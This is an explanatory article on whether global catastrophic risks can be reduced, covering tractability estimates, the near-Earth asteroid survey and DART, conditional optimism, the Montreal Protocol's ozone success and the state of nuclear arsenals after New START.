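# Whether unsolved global catastrophic risks can be reduced, and how optimism affects urgency

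## What tractability, optimism and urgency mean

A global catastrophic risk is a possible event that would severely harm people across the world. The standard modern examples are nuclear war, pandemics, climate change and advanced artificial intelligence, all unsolved. People who study these risks disagree about whether sustained work can reduce them, and about whether believing that it can gives people a reason to work or lets them relax. The two disputes get mixed up because the word "optimist" covers a position in each. A risk that work could easily reduce can still end in disaster because nobody does the work, while one beyond anyone's control may pass harmlessly by luck. So "work can reduce this" and "this will turn out well" are different claims, and evidence for one is often no evidence for the other.

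Existential risks are a narrower class, covering human extinction and the permanent loss of most of humanity's future prospects. *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)*, a guide from the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, compares a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, after which civilisation recovers, with one that kills everyone. The second war is about 1% worse if we count only people alive now, but enormously worse if we also count the generations who would never live. That conclusion depends on the moral premise that future people and their numbers matter. It also depends on a factual premise that gets less attention, that the surviving 1% would rebuild.

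Reducing a risk can mean ending it, making the event less likely, or making it less harmful. Vaccination ended smallpox. Deflecting an asteroid makes an impact less likely, while evacuating the area where a small one will land makes the impact less deadly. If we measure risk as expected harm (the probability of an event times the damage it would do), cutting probability or damage by the same proportion reduces the risk equally. A 1% chance of 100 million deaths is a million expected deaths, and halving either number reduces that to 500,000. This equivalence breaks down near extinction, where a modest cut in severity can determine whether anyone is left to recover. Risks are rarely ended completely, as smallpox was, and few people who say a risk can be reduced mean that it can be abolished.

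### What an extra dollar buys

Tractability, as EA Forum's *Tractability* defines it, is the degree to which a given increase in resources would solve a problem. The usual increase is a doubling, so the working question is what share of the problem would go away if twice as much money or labour went into it. The term belongs to a framework of three factors, which people in the effective altruism movement (who try to work out where money and labour do the most good) use to compare causes. Each factor is a ratio:

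- importance = good done ÷ share of the problem solved
- tractability = share of the problem solved ÷ percentage increase in resources
- neglectedness = percentage increase in resources ÷ extra dollar

Multiply them and the middle terms cancel, which leaves good done per extra dollar.

Suppose, for example, that a problem will kill a million people, the world spends $100 million on it, and doubling that sum would solve 10% of it. Solving 1% of the problem saves 10,000 lives, a 1% rise in spending solves 0.1% of it, and $1 million buys a 1% rise. Multiplying these gives 1,000 lives saved per extra $1 million, or $1,000 a life. If the world already spent $10 billion on the same problem, its importance and tractability would not change, but a 1% rise would cost $100 million, and saving each life would cost $100,000.

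As a convenient simplification, users of the framework treat a one-in-ten chance of solving a whole problem as equal to the certainty of solving a tenth of it. Importance is also less fixed than the formula implies, because the value of removing one danger depends on how likely the others are to do the same damage anyway.

### How much problems differ in tractability

One cause can easily be hundreds of times bigger than another, but Thomas Kwa argued in 2022 that tractability varies much less. When told that problem A is 300 times larger than problem B, people often respond that A might be 100 times less tractable, so B still deserves a good share of the effort. Kwa argued that "100 times less tractable" is a very strong claim.

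The argument assumes logarithmic returns, meaning that each doubling of resources solves about the same share of a problem. The share solved is *b* × log₂(*R* ÷ *R*₀), where *R*₀ is what people spend now, *R* is what they might spend, and *b* is the share that one doubling solves. Kwa set the baseline at *b* = 10%. A problem ten times harder has *b* = 1%, so solving 10% of it takes ten doublings, which multiply the budget by 2¹⁰, or 1,024. Few solvable problems look that hard. Kwa thought that with a thousand times the present resources, humanity would have far better than a one-in-ten chance of founding a colony on Mars, or of settling the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unproved conjecture about prime numbers. A single doubling would completely solve a problem ten times easier than the baseline, but few large, neglected problems that easy remain unsolved. That leaves most problems between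 1% and 100% per doubling, a hundredfold range.

Anyone who calls work on a catastrophic risk hopeless has to justify placing it outside the usual range of tractability, and Kwa listed the reasons that could do so. A solution may be physically impossible, as teleportation may be. There may also be no plan of attack. Richard Hamming, the Bell Labs mathematician, remarked that he and his colleagues never worked on time travel, teleportation or antigravity, however large the rewards, because they had no way to begin. Finally, returns may not be logarithmic. When a heap of rubbish is cleared from a yard, each cartload costs about the same, so the share cleared rises in proportion to spending rather than by a fixed amount with each doubling.

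The strongest reply to Kwa was that logarithmic returns are only a default assumption for problems we know little about. Suppose a problem is solved once spending passes some threshold, and nobody knows the threshold to within many orders of magnitude. Then the threshold is about as likely to lie between $1 million and $2 million as between $1 billion and $2 billion, and every doubling of spending has the same chance of crossing it. There is a little evidence that real problems behave this way, since mathematicians have proved a roughly constant percentage of open conjectures each year while the number of mathematicians grew exponentially. But knowledge of a particular problem overrides the assumption. When COVID-19 appeared, increasing vaccine spending from $1 million to $2 million would have achieved almost nothing, because neither amount could deliver doses to billions of people, whereas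 increasing it from $100 billion to $200 billion would clearly have mattered.

Failed attempts also provide this kind of knowledge. A school student who has spent a hundred hours on a mathematics problem and got nowhere has some reason to doubt that the next hundred will help. A field may also be neglected for a reason. One person who looked into funding adaptation to extreme heat gave up after finding no organisations to fund, so the neglect that raised the cause's score on one factor was a sign of difficulty on another. These problems make the hundredfold range less reliable as a measurement, but it is still a fairly useful starting bet, because people who despair of a problem then have to say which obstacle they have in mind.

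People also tend to redefine a problem so that most of it remains unsolved. For example, fewer than a tenth of the world's people are undernourished, but nobody describes world hunger as 90% solved. The asteroid problem was redefined in a similar way.

### The search for near-Earth asteroids

Near-Earth objects are asteroids and comets whose orbits bring them close to Earth's. In 1998 NASA committed to finding 90% of those wider than one kilometre within ten years. An impact by an object that size could disturb the global climate and kill billions of people. The programme, known as Spaceguard, cost NASA $3 million to $5 million a year for the next 12 years, about a third of what its headquarters staff spent on travel.

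It was also an unusually well-posed job. *Surveys, Astrometric Follow-up & Population Statistics* (2015) notes that the thousand or so objects in this class were thought to carry 90% of the impact risk, and that astronomers could measure their progress. The trick is rediscovery. If most of the objects that a telescope picks up tonight are already in the catalogue, the catalogue is nearly complete; if most are new, it is not. (The real calculation corrects for the fact that some asteroids are much harder to see.)

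Astronomers had catalogued about half of the large near-Earth objects by January 2004 (Morrison, 2004, *NEO News (01/15/04) Risk Reduction*). Morrison (2008), in *NEO News (07/01/08) Population and impact frequency*, reprinted an assessment by Alan Harris of the Space Science Institute that 742 of an estimated 940, or 79%, had been found. NASA's *Near-Earth Asteroids as of August 2025* (2025) lists 874 found and about 50 still to be found, which puts the catalogue close to 95% complete. Brucker (2026) reports that none of those found is a current threat.

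This was an easy problem by Kwa's baseline. NASA spent around $4 million a year, for a total of about $25 million by early 2004 and a little over $40 million by mid-2008. Total spending less than doubled between those dates, while the catalogue became almost 30 percentage points more complete, about three times the baseline rate. This estimate is rough because it leaves out earlier searches and the Air Force's share of the costs. *How cost-effective are efforts to detect near-Earth-objects?* (Newberry, 2021) puts the total at about $70 million in 2013 and $600 million by the time of writing, but the later results are harder to interpret because much of the new money went to smaller objects and to spacecraft.

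The estimated danger from asteroids fell sharply. Newberry, drawing on the philosopher Toby Ord, gives the chance of an impact by an object of one to ten kilometres as 1 in 5,000 for an average century and 1 in 120,000 for the coming one. For objects above ten kilometres, the only ones that might plausibly cause extinction, the odds fell from 1 in 1.5 million to 1 in 150 million. These figures are rough, and *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* quotes Ord's own warning that his numbers are meant to show only the right order of magnitude. The National Research Council's *Defending Planet Earth* (2010) expressed the change in average deaths per year, from over 1,000 before the survey to 91 with 85% of the large objects found. Part of that drop came from better estimates of how many asteroids exist and how much damage they do, rather than from finding individual asteroids.

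Morrison's 2004 newsletter printed an argument about whether finding asteroids makes anyone safer. David Tholen, an astronomer at the University of Hawaii, held that the risk had not changed at all, because an asteroid either is or isn't on course to hit us this century, and only moving it would change that. Harris replied that the remaining risk is the chance that any one unknown object will hit, multiplied by the number of unknown objects. Each discovery of a harmless asteroid lowers that number and leaves the chance per object the same, so the total falls. Both were right, because Tholen meant the physical danger, which stayed the same, while Harris meant the rational estimate of it, which fell. The survey reduced the risk only in the sense of showing that it was smaller than people had reason to fear, and it could instead have found an asteroid on its way here.

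In that case the survey would have been valuable only if people could act on the warning. To estimate the cost per life saved, Newberry accounts for this by dividing the cost by *P* × *D* × *A*, where *P* is the chance of an impact, *D* is the number of deaths it would cause and *A* is the chance that advance warning prevents them. With a cost of $600 million, *P* of 1 in 5,000, *D* of 1.9 billion and *A* of 1 in 20, the result is about $31,600 per life. The estimate of *P* is fairly reliable. *D* is based on an old assumption that a quarter of humanity would die. Newberry says *A* is a placeholder because nobody had ever deflected an asteroid.

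In September 2022, NASA's 570-kilogram DART spacecraft struck Dimorphos, a small moon of the asteroid Didymos, at about 6.6 kilometres a second. According to Ground News' *ESA's Hera Arrives at Didymos*, the collision shortened the moon's orbit from 11 hours 55 minutes to 11 hours 22 minutes. This showed that hitting an asteroid with a spacecraft can deflect it, but the method is not yet dependable. ESA, the European Space Agency, still lists as unknown the moon's exact mass and structure, and why the push was so much stronger than simulations had forecast. Its Hera probe is to measure these things, and ESA (2025) expected it to arrive in November 2026. Despite the successful test, officials quoted by The Washington Times (2026) said in February 2026 that humanity had no means of deflecting an asteroid ready for use.

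In 2005, with the first goal in sight, the US Congress gave NASA the larger goal of finding 90% of objects wider than 140 metres. An object of that size could wreck a region but not the world. NASA's 2025 tally lists 11,373 of these as found and about 14,000 as missing, which makes the search 45% complete. *The NEO Surveyor Near Earth Asteroid Known Object Model* (Grav, 2023) put it at 38% and projected about 76% after a new space telescope, NEO Surveyor, has searched for five years. The asteroid search is therefore 95% done by the first goal but less than half done by the second. *Placing the Near-Earth Object Impact Probability in Context* (2025) estimates that an object over 140 metres hits Earth roughly once in 11,000 years. The estimate is based on three hits among five million simulated objects, so one hit more or fewer would have shifted it by a third.

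Harris doubted that the larger goal was worth its price. He compared the remaining risk of death by asteroid with that of death in a fireworks accident, and pointed out that costs rise steeply as the targets get smaller. Newberry's figures for finishing the work on kilometre-sized objects look more favourable, at $75,000 a life for a further $1.2 billion, but they leave out the 1-in-20 factor used for the earlier work. Including it raises the cost to about $1.5 million a life, nearly fifty times the cost per life of the first $600 million. There is no plan for dealing with comets on very long orbits, which would give a few years' warning at most, and the National Research Council considered a complete catalogue of them far beyond any proposed survey.

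### Optimism, fatalism and efficacy

Hope about asteroids was justified, but it depended on astronomers looking for them. In *Conditional Optimism*, the economist Paul Romer distinguished two kinds of optimism. Complacent optimism is the attitude of a child waiting for presents. Conditional optimism is the attitude of a child who is considering building a treehouse and thinks that with some wood, some nails and a few friends, it could be really good.

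Romer's reason for caring came from the theory of economic growth. Over two centuries, the quantities of natural resources that people extract each year rose a hundredfold or more, yet prices showed no long-run tendency to rise, because people kept inventing better ways to extract them. In Romer's theory, such progress results from what people do in response to incentives, so policy matters more than it would if progress happened regardless of incentives. He concluded that there is "no logical connection between optimism and complacency". On climate, he proposed a tax on greenhouse gases that starts small and rises steadily, to encourage inventors to work on replacing fossil fuels rather than making them cheaper.

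The logic seems right, but Romer also claimed that pessimism tends to produce denial, procrastination and apathy, while conditional optimism "brings out the best in us". He gave no data for this psychological claim in the essay, and he granted that there is a grain of truth in the opposite view. He also promised that the work would seem painless in hindsight, which would appeal to complacent optimists, like the child waiting for presents.

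A person's outlook can be split into separate probabilities. Suppose someone gives a good outcome a 90% chance if people do the necessary work and a 30% chance if they don't, and thinks there is only a 20% chance that they will. Her overall estimate is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.3, or 42%. She is a conditional optimist because she thinks the work would add 60 percentage points, even though she expects things to go badly. An outcome optimist believes that things will probably turn out well whatever people do, and might put the two chances at 90% and 88%. A fatalist believes that nothing anyone does will change the outcome, and might put both at 10%. Both the outcome optimist and the fatalist think the work would make little or no difference. Outcome optimism can easily lead to complacency, meaning reduced effort that follows from believing a danger is small or that others are dealing with it, but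 complacency does not follow from believing that effort can reduce the danger.

Even a person who sees a large gap between the two chances may doubt their own part in closing it. Psychologists separate personal efficacy, the belief that one's own action makes a difference, from collective efficacy, the belief that people can bring about the change they want by acting together. Almost nobody can do anything about an asteroid alone, for example, but a few telescope crews did a great deal on a small budget. Romer's essay illustrates low collective efficacy with the richest child in the neighbourhood, who says there is no point in starting the treehouse because none of the others will join in. Studies of such beliefs, including the experiments on hopeful and alarming messages, often report their results as *r*, a correlation from −1 to 1, where 0 means no straight-line relation, 0.1 a weak one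 and 0.5 a strong one. Others report *d*, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation (the typical spread of individual scores), where 0.2 is a small difference and 0.8 a large one.

### Urgency

Urgency is the judgement that action must come soon because delay would make the outcome worse. People also use the word for a feeling of alarm and for acting in haste, and these need not occur together.

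A judgement that something is urgent can be sound before there is anything to feel alarmed about. The National Research Council pointed out that changing an asteroid's orbit takes years to decades of preparation, and early measurements of an orbit are too imprecise to show for certain that it ends in a collision. A government that waits for certainty may therefore wait until deflection is impossible. It is more sensible to set in advance a probability of collision, well below 100%, at which work begins. The urgency here comes from how long the work takes compared with the warning time, not from the size of the danger, which determines how much the work is worth.

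Alarm can pass without leading to much action. In 1994 a comet broke up and struck Jupiter, leaving scars that were visible to astronomers for months. In December 2004 astronomers briefly thought Apophis, an asteroid almost 300 metres across, had a real chance of hitting Earth in 2029, before further observations ruled it out. Congress responded to such scares with studies and mandates, including the 140-metre goal, but NASA's spending on the search stayed at a few million dollars a year. The first large increase, to $20.4 million, came in the budget request for 2011, five years after the 140-metre mandate, when NASA had started planning to send astronauts to an asteroid and needed to find a suitable one.

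## The ozone layer: a global threat brought under control

The asteroid survey reduced a risk mostly by showing that no large asteroid was heading for Earth. Ozone depletion is a harder test of whether global risks can be reduced, because industry was causing a real danger that grew until governments stepped in.

Ozone is a form of oxygen found mainly in the stratosphere, 15 to 30 kilometres up, where it absorbs ultraviolet light that would otherwise cause skin cancer and cataracts and damage crops. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are non-flammable, non-toxic and hardly react with other substances. Manufacturers used them in refrigerators from the 1930s, and later in spray cans. NASA's *Ozone Hole Reaches Its 2026 Maximum* (2026) explains why their stability was harmful. Nothing near the ground breaks CFCs down, so they circulate for decades. Once they drift high enough, ultraviolet light splits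 them and releases chlorine, a catalyst that can destroy many ozone molecules per atom.

Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California, Irvine, warned in 1974 that CFCs could deplete the ozone layer, before anyone had measured a loss. The United States banned CFCs from most spray cans in 1978, but other uses kept growing. The science also became less alarming for a while, as the US National Academy of Sciences lowered its estimate of the eventual ozone loss from about 16% in 1979 to between 2% and 4% in 1984.

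A year later, scientists from the British Antarctic Survey reported that ozone above their Halley station was thinning dramatically every spring. Scientists usually measure ozone in Dobson units (100 units equal a layer of pure ozone one millimetre thick at ground level) and call an area with a reading below 220 a hole. The lowest reading over Antarctica fell from 194 units in 1979 to 124 in 1985 and 73 in 1994. Nobody had predicted this loss. In the extreme cold of the Antarctic stratosphere, chlorine reacts on the surfaces of cloud particles and destroys ozone far faster than the 1974 theory implied.

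### A treaty that began too small

Two dozen countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, while research aircraft were still collecting the measurements that tied the ozone hole to chlorine. Its first targets were modest. Richer countries would freeze their use of the main CFCs at 1986 levels, cut it by 20% by the mid-1990s and halve it by the end of the decade. They would also freeze halons, which are used in fire extinguishers. Poorer countries had ten more years to comply.

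Halving CFC use would not have saved the ozone layer. The chemicals last so long that chlorine keeps building up unless emissions fall very steeply, and the US Environmental Protection Agency had estimated that holding chlorine levels steady would take an immediate cut of about 85%. But the treaty also required its members to review the targets as the science changed, and they soon tightened them. In London in 1990, they agreed to end CFC production by 2000. In Copenhagen in 1992, they moved the deadline to 1996 for richer countries and extended the treaty's controls to HCFCs, less harmful substitutes that many firms had adopted as a stopgap. Poorer countries had until 2010 to phase out CFCs.

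The next substitutes, hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), do not deplete ozone but are powerful greenhouse gases, so members agreed in Kigali in 2016 to phase them down too. According to the UN assessment cited in the International Ozone Commission's *World Ozone Day 2026* (2026), this should avoid 0.3 to 0.5°C of warming by 2100.

Every country eventually joined the Protocol, and they have phased out nearly 99% of the substances it bans, as Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) reports. The atmosphere responds much more slowly. In IT-Online's *2025 ozone hole ranks as 5th-smallest since 1992* (2025), Stephen Montzka of the US agency NOAA says that levels of these substances in the Antarctic stratosphere peaked around 2000. They have since fallen about a third of the way back to where they were before the ozone hole appeared.

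The UN's 2022 scientific assessment projected that ozone would return to 1980 levels by around 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere, dates that WMO (the World Meteorological Organization) repeats. The full successor report is due at the end of 2026, according to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026). The Pulse of NH's *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026), published in November, put Antarctic recovery slightly later, in the 2070s.

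The size of the hole in a single year is a poor guide to this trend. The 2025 hole was the fifth smallest since 1992, and the 2026 hole was the seventh largest in 48 years of records. NOAA (2026) attributes the larger hole to an unusually strong polar vortex, the ring of wind that traps cold air over Antarctica. Paul Newman, who has long led NASA's ozone research, estimated that the 2026 hole would have been one to two million square miles larger if chlorine and bromine had been at their 2000 levels, a difference of 10 to 20% that the weather can easily hide. So far, the Protocol's main achievement has been to stop the hole from growing.

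The recovery also depends on an exemption that has aged badly. The negotiators left out ozone-depleting chemicals that factories use up as raw material for other products. As Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026), in *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer*, explain, the exemption assumed that only 0.5% of the amount produced would leak. Negotiators also expected production to decline. Instead, Down To Earth reports, this use rose by 163% between 2000 and 2024, and the leakage is nearer 3.6%. Together these make the emissions about 19 times what one would expect from the old leakage rate and the 2000 level of use. At current rates they would delay recovery in the middle latitudes by about seven years, to 2073. (Subtracting seven years gives 2066, not WMO's 2040, so the study must define recovery differently, probably by the amount of chlorine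 and bromine in the air rather than by ozone itself.)

### The world avoided

Newman, Oman and colleagues (2009), in *What would have happened to the ozone layer*, simulated a world in which ozone-depleting substances were never regulated. In their model, chemistry, radiation and winds affected one another. They assumed that production of these substances grew by 3% a year indefinitely, which would make production in 2065 ten times that of 1987.

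The simulated world loses 17% of its ozone by 2020 and two-thirds by 2065. Newman also presented the 2065 result at a meeting of geophysicists, which Live Science's *Climate Success Story* covered. The global average today is around 300 Dobson units, so a two-thirds loss would reduce it to about 100, less than half the level that now counts as a hole.

Some of the damage would have come late and suddenly. In the scenario simulated in *What would have happened to the ozone layer*, ozone in the tropical lower stratosphere stays constant until about 2053, then falls to almost nothing by 2058. A government that watched only tropical ozone would have seen no reason to act for three-quarters of a century. The collapse comes when changes in circulation make more air rise in the tropics, which cools that layer until the fast reactions that cause the Antarctic ozone hole can begin there. By 2060,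 the ultraviolet light that causes sunburn has more than doubled in the northern midlatitude summer.

The blog review *It's official* points out that the model leaves out the effect of the extra CFCs, which are greenhouse gases, on sea surface temperatures. It also does not properly capture how stronger ultraviolet light would change the chemistry of the lower atmosphere. The simulation's assumption that nobody restricts these chemicals, even as summer sunlight becomes dangerous, matters more. Real governments would surely have acted well before 2065, and the United States had already banned most CFC sprays. The two-thirds loss therefore measures the harm of never regulating, and the Protocol deserves credit only for the harm avoided by acting in 1987 rather than when the damage became intolerable. That could still be very large, because even with the Protocol, ozone-depleting substances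 peaked 13 years after the signing, and the Antarctic ozone layer will need more than six decades after that peak to recover.

### Why it could be solved

A handful of chemical companies made most of the world's CFCs, and DuPont alone made about a quarter. Governments could therefore control the problem at a few dozen factories instead of in hundreds of millions of homes. CFCs were also a small part of the economy, and even at DuPont they made up only about 2% of sales. People could keep using refrigeration because only the coolant had to change.

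The treaty gave countries an economic reason to join by restricting trade with those that stayed out. In 1990, members stopped importing CFCs from non-members. They later stopped exporting CFCs to them and restricted trade in products that contained CFCs. Once the largest markets had joined, a country outside the treaty had fewer places to buy or sell CFCs.

Poorer countries objected that richer ones had caused the damage and now wanted everyone to pay for more expensive substitutes. China and India stayed out of the treaty at first. At the London meeting, governments responded by creating the Multilateral Fund, which pays for developing countries to convert their factories. The fund works through UN agencies and the World Bank, according to WMO's *Expanding the Watch*. China joined the treaty in 1991 and India in 1992.

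The legal scholar Cass Sunstein thought that the main explanation was simpler. In *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007), he compared what the ozone treaty and the 1997 Kyoto climate treaty offered the United States, using official and academic estimates from the time:

| US estimates | Benefits to the US | Costs to the US |
|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol, all members comply | $3,575 billion | $21 billion |
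| Same cuts, US acting alone | $1,373 billion | $21 billion |
| Kyoto Protocol | $12 billion | $325 billion |

On these figures, the United States would have gained about 65 times what it spent even if no other country had acted. Countries usually prefer to let others pay to solve a global problem, but the United States, the country that mattered most, had little reason to. The exact ratio is unreliable because most of the benefit was the value that officials placed on preventing several million skin cancer deaths by 2165, many of them among people not yet born. But even if the benefits had been ten times smaller, the United States would still have gained from acting alone.

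### Did substitutes or rules come first?

Governments and companies might have agreed to act because they already had substitutes for CFCs. If so, technology had made the change easy, and the treaty would be a poor model for problems that have no technical solution yet. But the prospect of regulation might instead have led companies to develop the substitutes, in which case waiting for the technology would have been a mistake.

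There is decent evidence that substitutes came first. DuPont had identified several candidate chemicals in the 1970s, and American firms had already taken CFCs out of spray cans at little cost. When DuPont endorsed international limits in September 1986, it said it could have alternatives ready in about five years. Some European officials suspected that the company wanted a treaty to sell its new, more expensive products.

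But the timing of DuPont's research into CFC substitutes suggests that regulation came before the substitutes. The company wound the programme down around 1980, when a new US administration seemed unlikely to regulate, and revived it in 1986, when regulation looked likely again. DuPont explained that the substitutes would cost several times as much as CFCs, so nobody would buy them while CFCs remained legal. In 1987 the main replacements for refrigeration were not yet on the market and still needed years of toxicity tests. The electronics industry used a CFC to clean circuit boards and had considered it nearly irreplaceable. After the treaty, it found that it could use water-based cleaners or skip the cleaning, sometimes saving money.

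DuPont's final decision to stop making CFCs owed more to new evidence about the atmosphere. In 1975 the company had promised in newspaper advertisements to stop if reputable evidence showed CFCs were a health hazard. Three US senators reminded it of this promise early in 1988, but in March it refused to stop. Later that month, a panel organised by NASA reported that ozone was thinning over the populated northern latitudes as well as Antarctica. Within days DuPont announced that it would stop production.

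The second reading fits the sequence of events better. Laboratory candidates made it possible to consider rules, but industry turned those candidates into products because it expected rules. The negotiators needed some conditional optimism, a belief that industry could find replacements if it had to. They did not need to believe that the treaty would succeed completely, and some of the experts didn't. Richard Stolarski, one of Newman's co-authors, told NASA Earth Observatory that he had not thought the Protocol "would work as well as it has". People with quite different expectations could agree to a 50% cut, and each successful round of replacement made the next target easier to accept.

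### What a past success can prove

Braun (2023), in *Ozone layer recovers, limiting global warming by 0.5 Celsius*, reported that Petteri Taalas, then head of the WMO, said "ozone action sets a precedent for climate action". This kind of argument suffers from selection bias, since people cite the ozone layer because it went well and would have cited something else if it had gone badly.

Suppose there have been 20 comparable global problems. If each had a 50% chance of being solved, at least one success would be practically certain. If each had only a 5% chance, the probability of at least one success would still be 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. So the existence of a success favours the 50% rate over the 5% rate by only about three to two. To estimate how often humanity solves such problems, researchers would have to list them before checking which were solved.

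The ozone case shows that countries will sometimes give up a profitable technology to prevent a distant, invisible harm, contrary to the fatalist claim that they never do. It also identifies causes that can be looked for elsewhere: few producers, a benefit large enough to justify acting alone, penalties for countries that stayed out, and money for those that could not afford to join. Montreal gives some reason for confidence about other risks that share these features, but very little about risks that lack them.

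People who heard about the ozone hole in the 1980s and then heard nothing more may conclude that scientists exaggerated, because no disaster follows either a false alarm or a successful response. For ozone, the two are fairly easy to tell apart, because the hole did appear and it stopped growing after emissions fell. But showing what the cuts prevented requires a simulation, since there is no second planet where emissions weren't cut to compare with ours.

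The Y2K computer problem offers a comparison. Many programs stored years as two digits, so they would read 2000 as 1900. Governments and companies spent an estimated $300 billion to $600 billion worldwide on repairs, and very little broke when the date came. Sceptics pointed out that countries such as Italy and South Korea, which had started late and spent much less, did not fare noticeably worse.

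That is evidence that some of the money was wasted, but it doesn't show that the fault was imaginary. The late starters used much of the same commercial software, which its makers had already repaired at other customers' expense, and many depended less on old custom-built systems. Some of the faults that were missed did harm. In Sheffield, a hospital computer miscalculated the ages of pregnant women, and more than 150 of them received the wrong estimate of their risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome.

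## Nuclear war: fewer warheads, a continuing danger

Nuclear weapons, like CFCs, come from a few producers, in this case nine governments. But each government thinks its weapons keep it safe, and unlike CFCs, the weapons have no technical substitute. Even so, the number of warheads has fallen by 83%, from about 70,300 at the peak in 1986 to 12,187 at the start of 2026, according to *Status of World Nuclear Forces* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025), a running count by the Federation of American Scientists. Most of the drop came in the 1990s.

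About 2,400 of the remaining warheads are retired and waiting to be dismantled. The other 9,745 are in military stockpiles. That number rose in 2025 for the ninth year in a row, according to Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *World Divided over Nuclear Weapons as Arsenals Grow* (2026). L'Orient Today's *Monitor sees concerning rise in deployed nuclear weapons* reports that the usable stockpile grew by 141 warheads in a year when the total fell by 144. The total is still falling only because the United States and Russia are dismantling old warheads faster than new ones enter service. Kristensen and Korda (2026), in *World nuclear forces*, a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, think the total may soon stop falling. They estimate that in January 2026 militaries had 4,012 warheads deployed with missiles and aircraft, and kept 2,100 to 2,200 of these on high alert.

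### How the arsenals shrank

The politics of nuclear weapons changed before the number of warheads fell. In 1985 Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev jointly declared that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". Mint's *Trump, Xi and Putin revive Reagan-Gorbachev nuclear pledge* credits the declaration with helping to make later agreements possible. At Reykjavik the next year, the two leaders discussed abolishing nuclear weapons, but the talks broke down over Reagan's plan for a missile defence system. In 1987 they signed the INF Treaty, which eliminated a whole class of missiles, and in 1991 START I required large cuts in long-range forces.

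These treaties limited missiles, bombers and the warheads deployed on them, but none required either country to dismantle a warhead. Governments made some of the fastest cuts on their own, without any treaty. In September 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would scrap its nuclear artillery shells and short-range missiles and take tactical nuclear weapons off its ships. Gorbachev replied with similar measures within days. The US stockpile fell from about 19,000 warheads to about 13,700 over the following year, more than two years before START I came into force. The Soviet Union was collapsing at the time, and by 1996 Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine had sent the Soviet warheads on their territory back to Russia.

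Cuts made this way are quick, but a later government can easily reverse them. The United States is now developing a nuclear cruise missile for its submarines, which Kristensen and Korda describe as a direct violation of a pledge it made in 1992. Treaties take longer and often fail. START II, signed in 1993, never took effect. But those that do take effect can provide inspections. New START, which Barack Obama and Dmitry Medvedev signed in 2010, capped each side at 1,550 deployed long-range warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers. It also allowed each side up to 18 inspections a year, according to Outlook India's *Can Trump Bring China and Russia Together* (2026).

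### After New START

New START expired in February 2026 with nothing to replace it. Russia had offered to keep to the warhead limits for another year if the United States did the same. Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) reported that Washington had turned the offer down because it wanted a better agreement that included China. Inspections had already stopped during the COVID-19 pandemic, and the treaty's end also removed a source of official figures on the two largest arsenals.

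Neither country would need new missiles to exceed the old limits. The Washington Times reported in June 2026 that Russia could put more warheads on each missile as it modernises its forces, and that the United States could do the same with its existing launchers or bring empty launchers back into use.

China has resisted joining talks because its arsenal is much smaller, at about 620 warheads compared with more than 5,000 each for Russia and the United States. But its arsenal is growing, and SIPRI estimates that China already has more launchers for intercontinental missiles than either Russia or the United States. Britain raised its ceiling from 225 warheads to 260 in 2021. VietNamNet's *Nga cảnh báo về khoảng trống nguy hiểm* reports that France plans to enlarge its arsenal and has stopped disclosing its size, and that Russia wants British and French weapons included in future talks. India,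 Pakistan and North Korea are also thought to be adding warheads.

Engineering problems have slowed some of this. The new American land-based missile, Sentinel, is at least four years late and about 81% over its original projected cost. Russia's Sarmat is more than eight years behind schedule, and most of its test launches have failed.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1970 requires its members, including the first five nuclear powers, to negotiate towards disarmament. Members meet roughly every five years to review it. The 2015 and 2022 conferences ended without an agreed final document, and the next was scheduled for New York in April and May 2026. Review conferences can put pressure on governments but can't cap their arsenals. Kristensen and colleagues argue that the nuclear powers' long-term plans already conflict with the treaty's objective and spirit.

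On 19 November 2026 Donald Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin met in Shenzhen and repeated the Reagan-Gorbachev pledge. They also promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but Gulf News' *'No winners in nuclear war'* points out that they did not set a deadline, agree on a format for negotiations or commit to a new treaty.

### Warheads, probability and harm

Cutting the number of nuclear warheads does not automatically reduce the probability that someone uses them or the harm they would do.

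A false alarm in 1979 illustrates the danger. On 9 November, screens at the North American air defence headquarters in Colorado and at the Pentagon showed a full-scale Soviet missile attack. Missile crews received a preliminary warning, and fighters and the president's airborne command post took off, though the president was not aboard. Within about six minutes, officers had checked with the satellite and radar stations, which had detected nothing. A test scenario had got into the live warning system. The episode is better documented than most near misses because a Senate report described it the following year.

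The same fault would have shown the same false attack on the screens even if each side had owned a tenth as many warheads. The danger depended on the reliability of the warning system, the half-hour or less that an incoming missile takes to arrive, and plans that allowed a president to launch before it landed. Two thousand warheads on high alert are enough for that danger to continue.

Some cuts could make war more likely. A country with only a few missiles in known locations might fear losing all of them in a surprise attack, and so feel pressure to fire early. The risk also depends on the type of weapon. A land-based missile carrying ten warheads is a tempting target because an attacker can destroy all ten with one or two of its own, which is why START II included a ban on such missiles. Submarines are harder to find, so their crews can wait before firing, but missiles fired from a submarine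 close to its target leave the other side less time to check a warning.

The cuts of the 1990s probably lowered the probability of use, mainly because they removed weapons like nuclear artillery shells. These sat near the front line, where an advancing army could have overrun them, so commanders would have had a reason to use them early. There are also fewer warheads to steal or mishandle. But the 83% fall in warheads is not evidence that the probability of war fell by as much.

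The harm depends on the targets as well as the number of warheads, and much of it might come from changes in the weather. According to the nuclear winter hypothesis, burning cities would send soot into the stratosphere, where rain cannot wash it out, and the soot would block sunlight for years and ruin harvests. Lili Xia and colleagues simulated this in a 2022 study in *Nature Food*. In their smallest case, India and Pakistan use 100 weapons about the size of the Hiroshima bomb. The explosions kill 27 million people, and by the end of the second year there is no food for another 255 million. In their largest case, the United States, Russia and their allies use 4,400 larger weapons, which kill 360 million people directly and leave over 5 billion without food.

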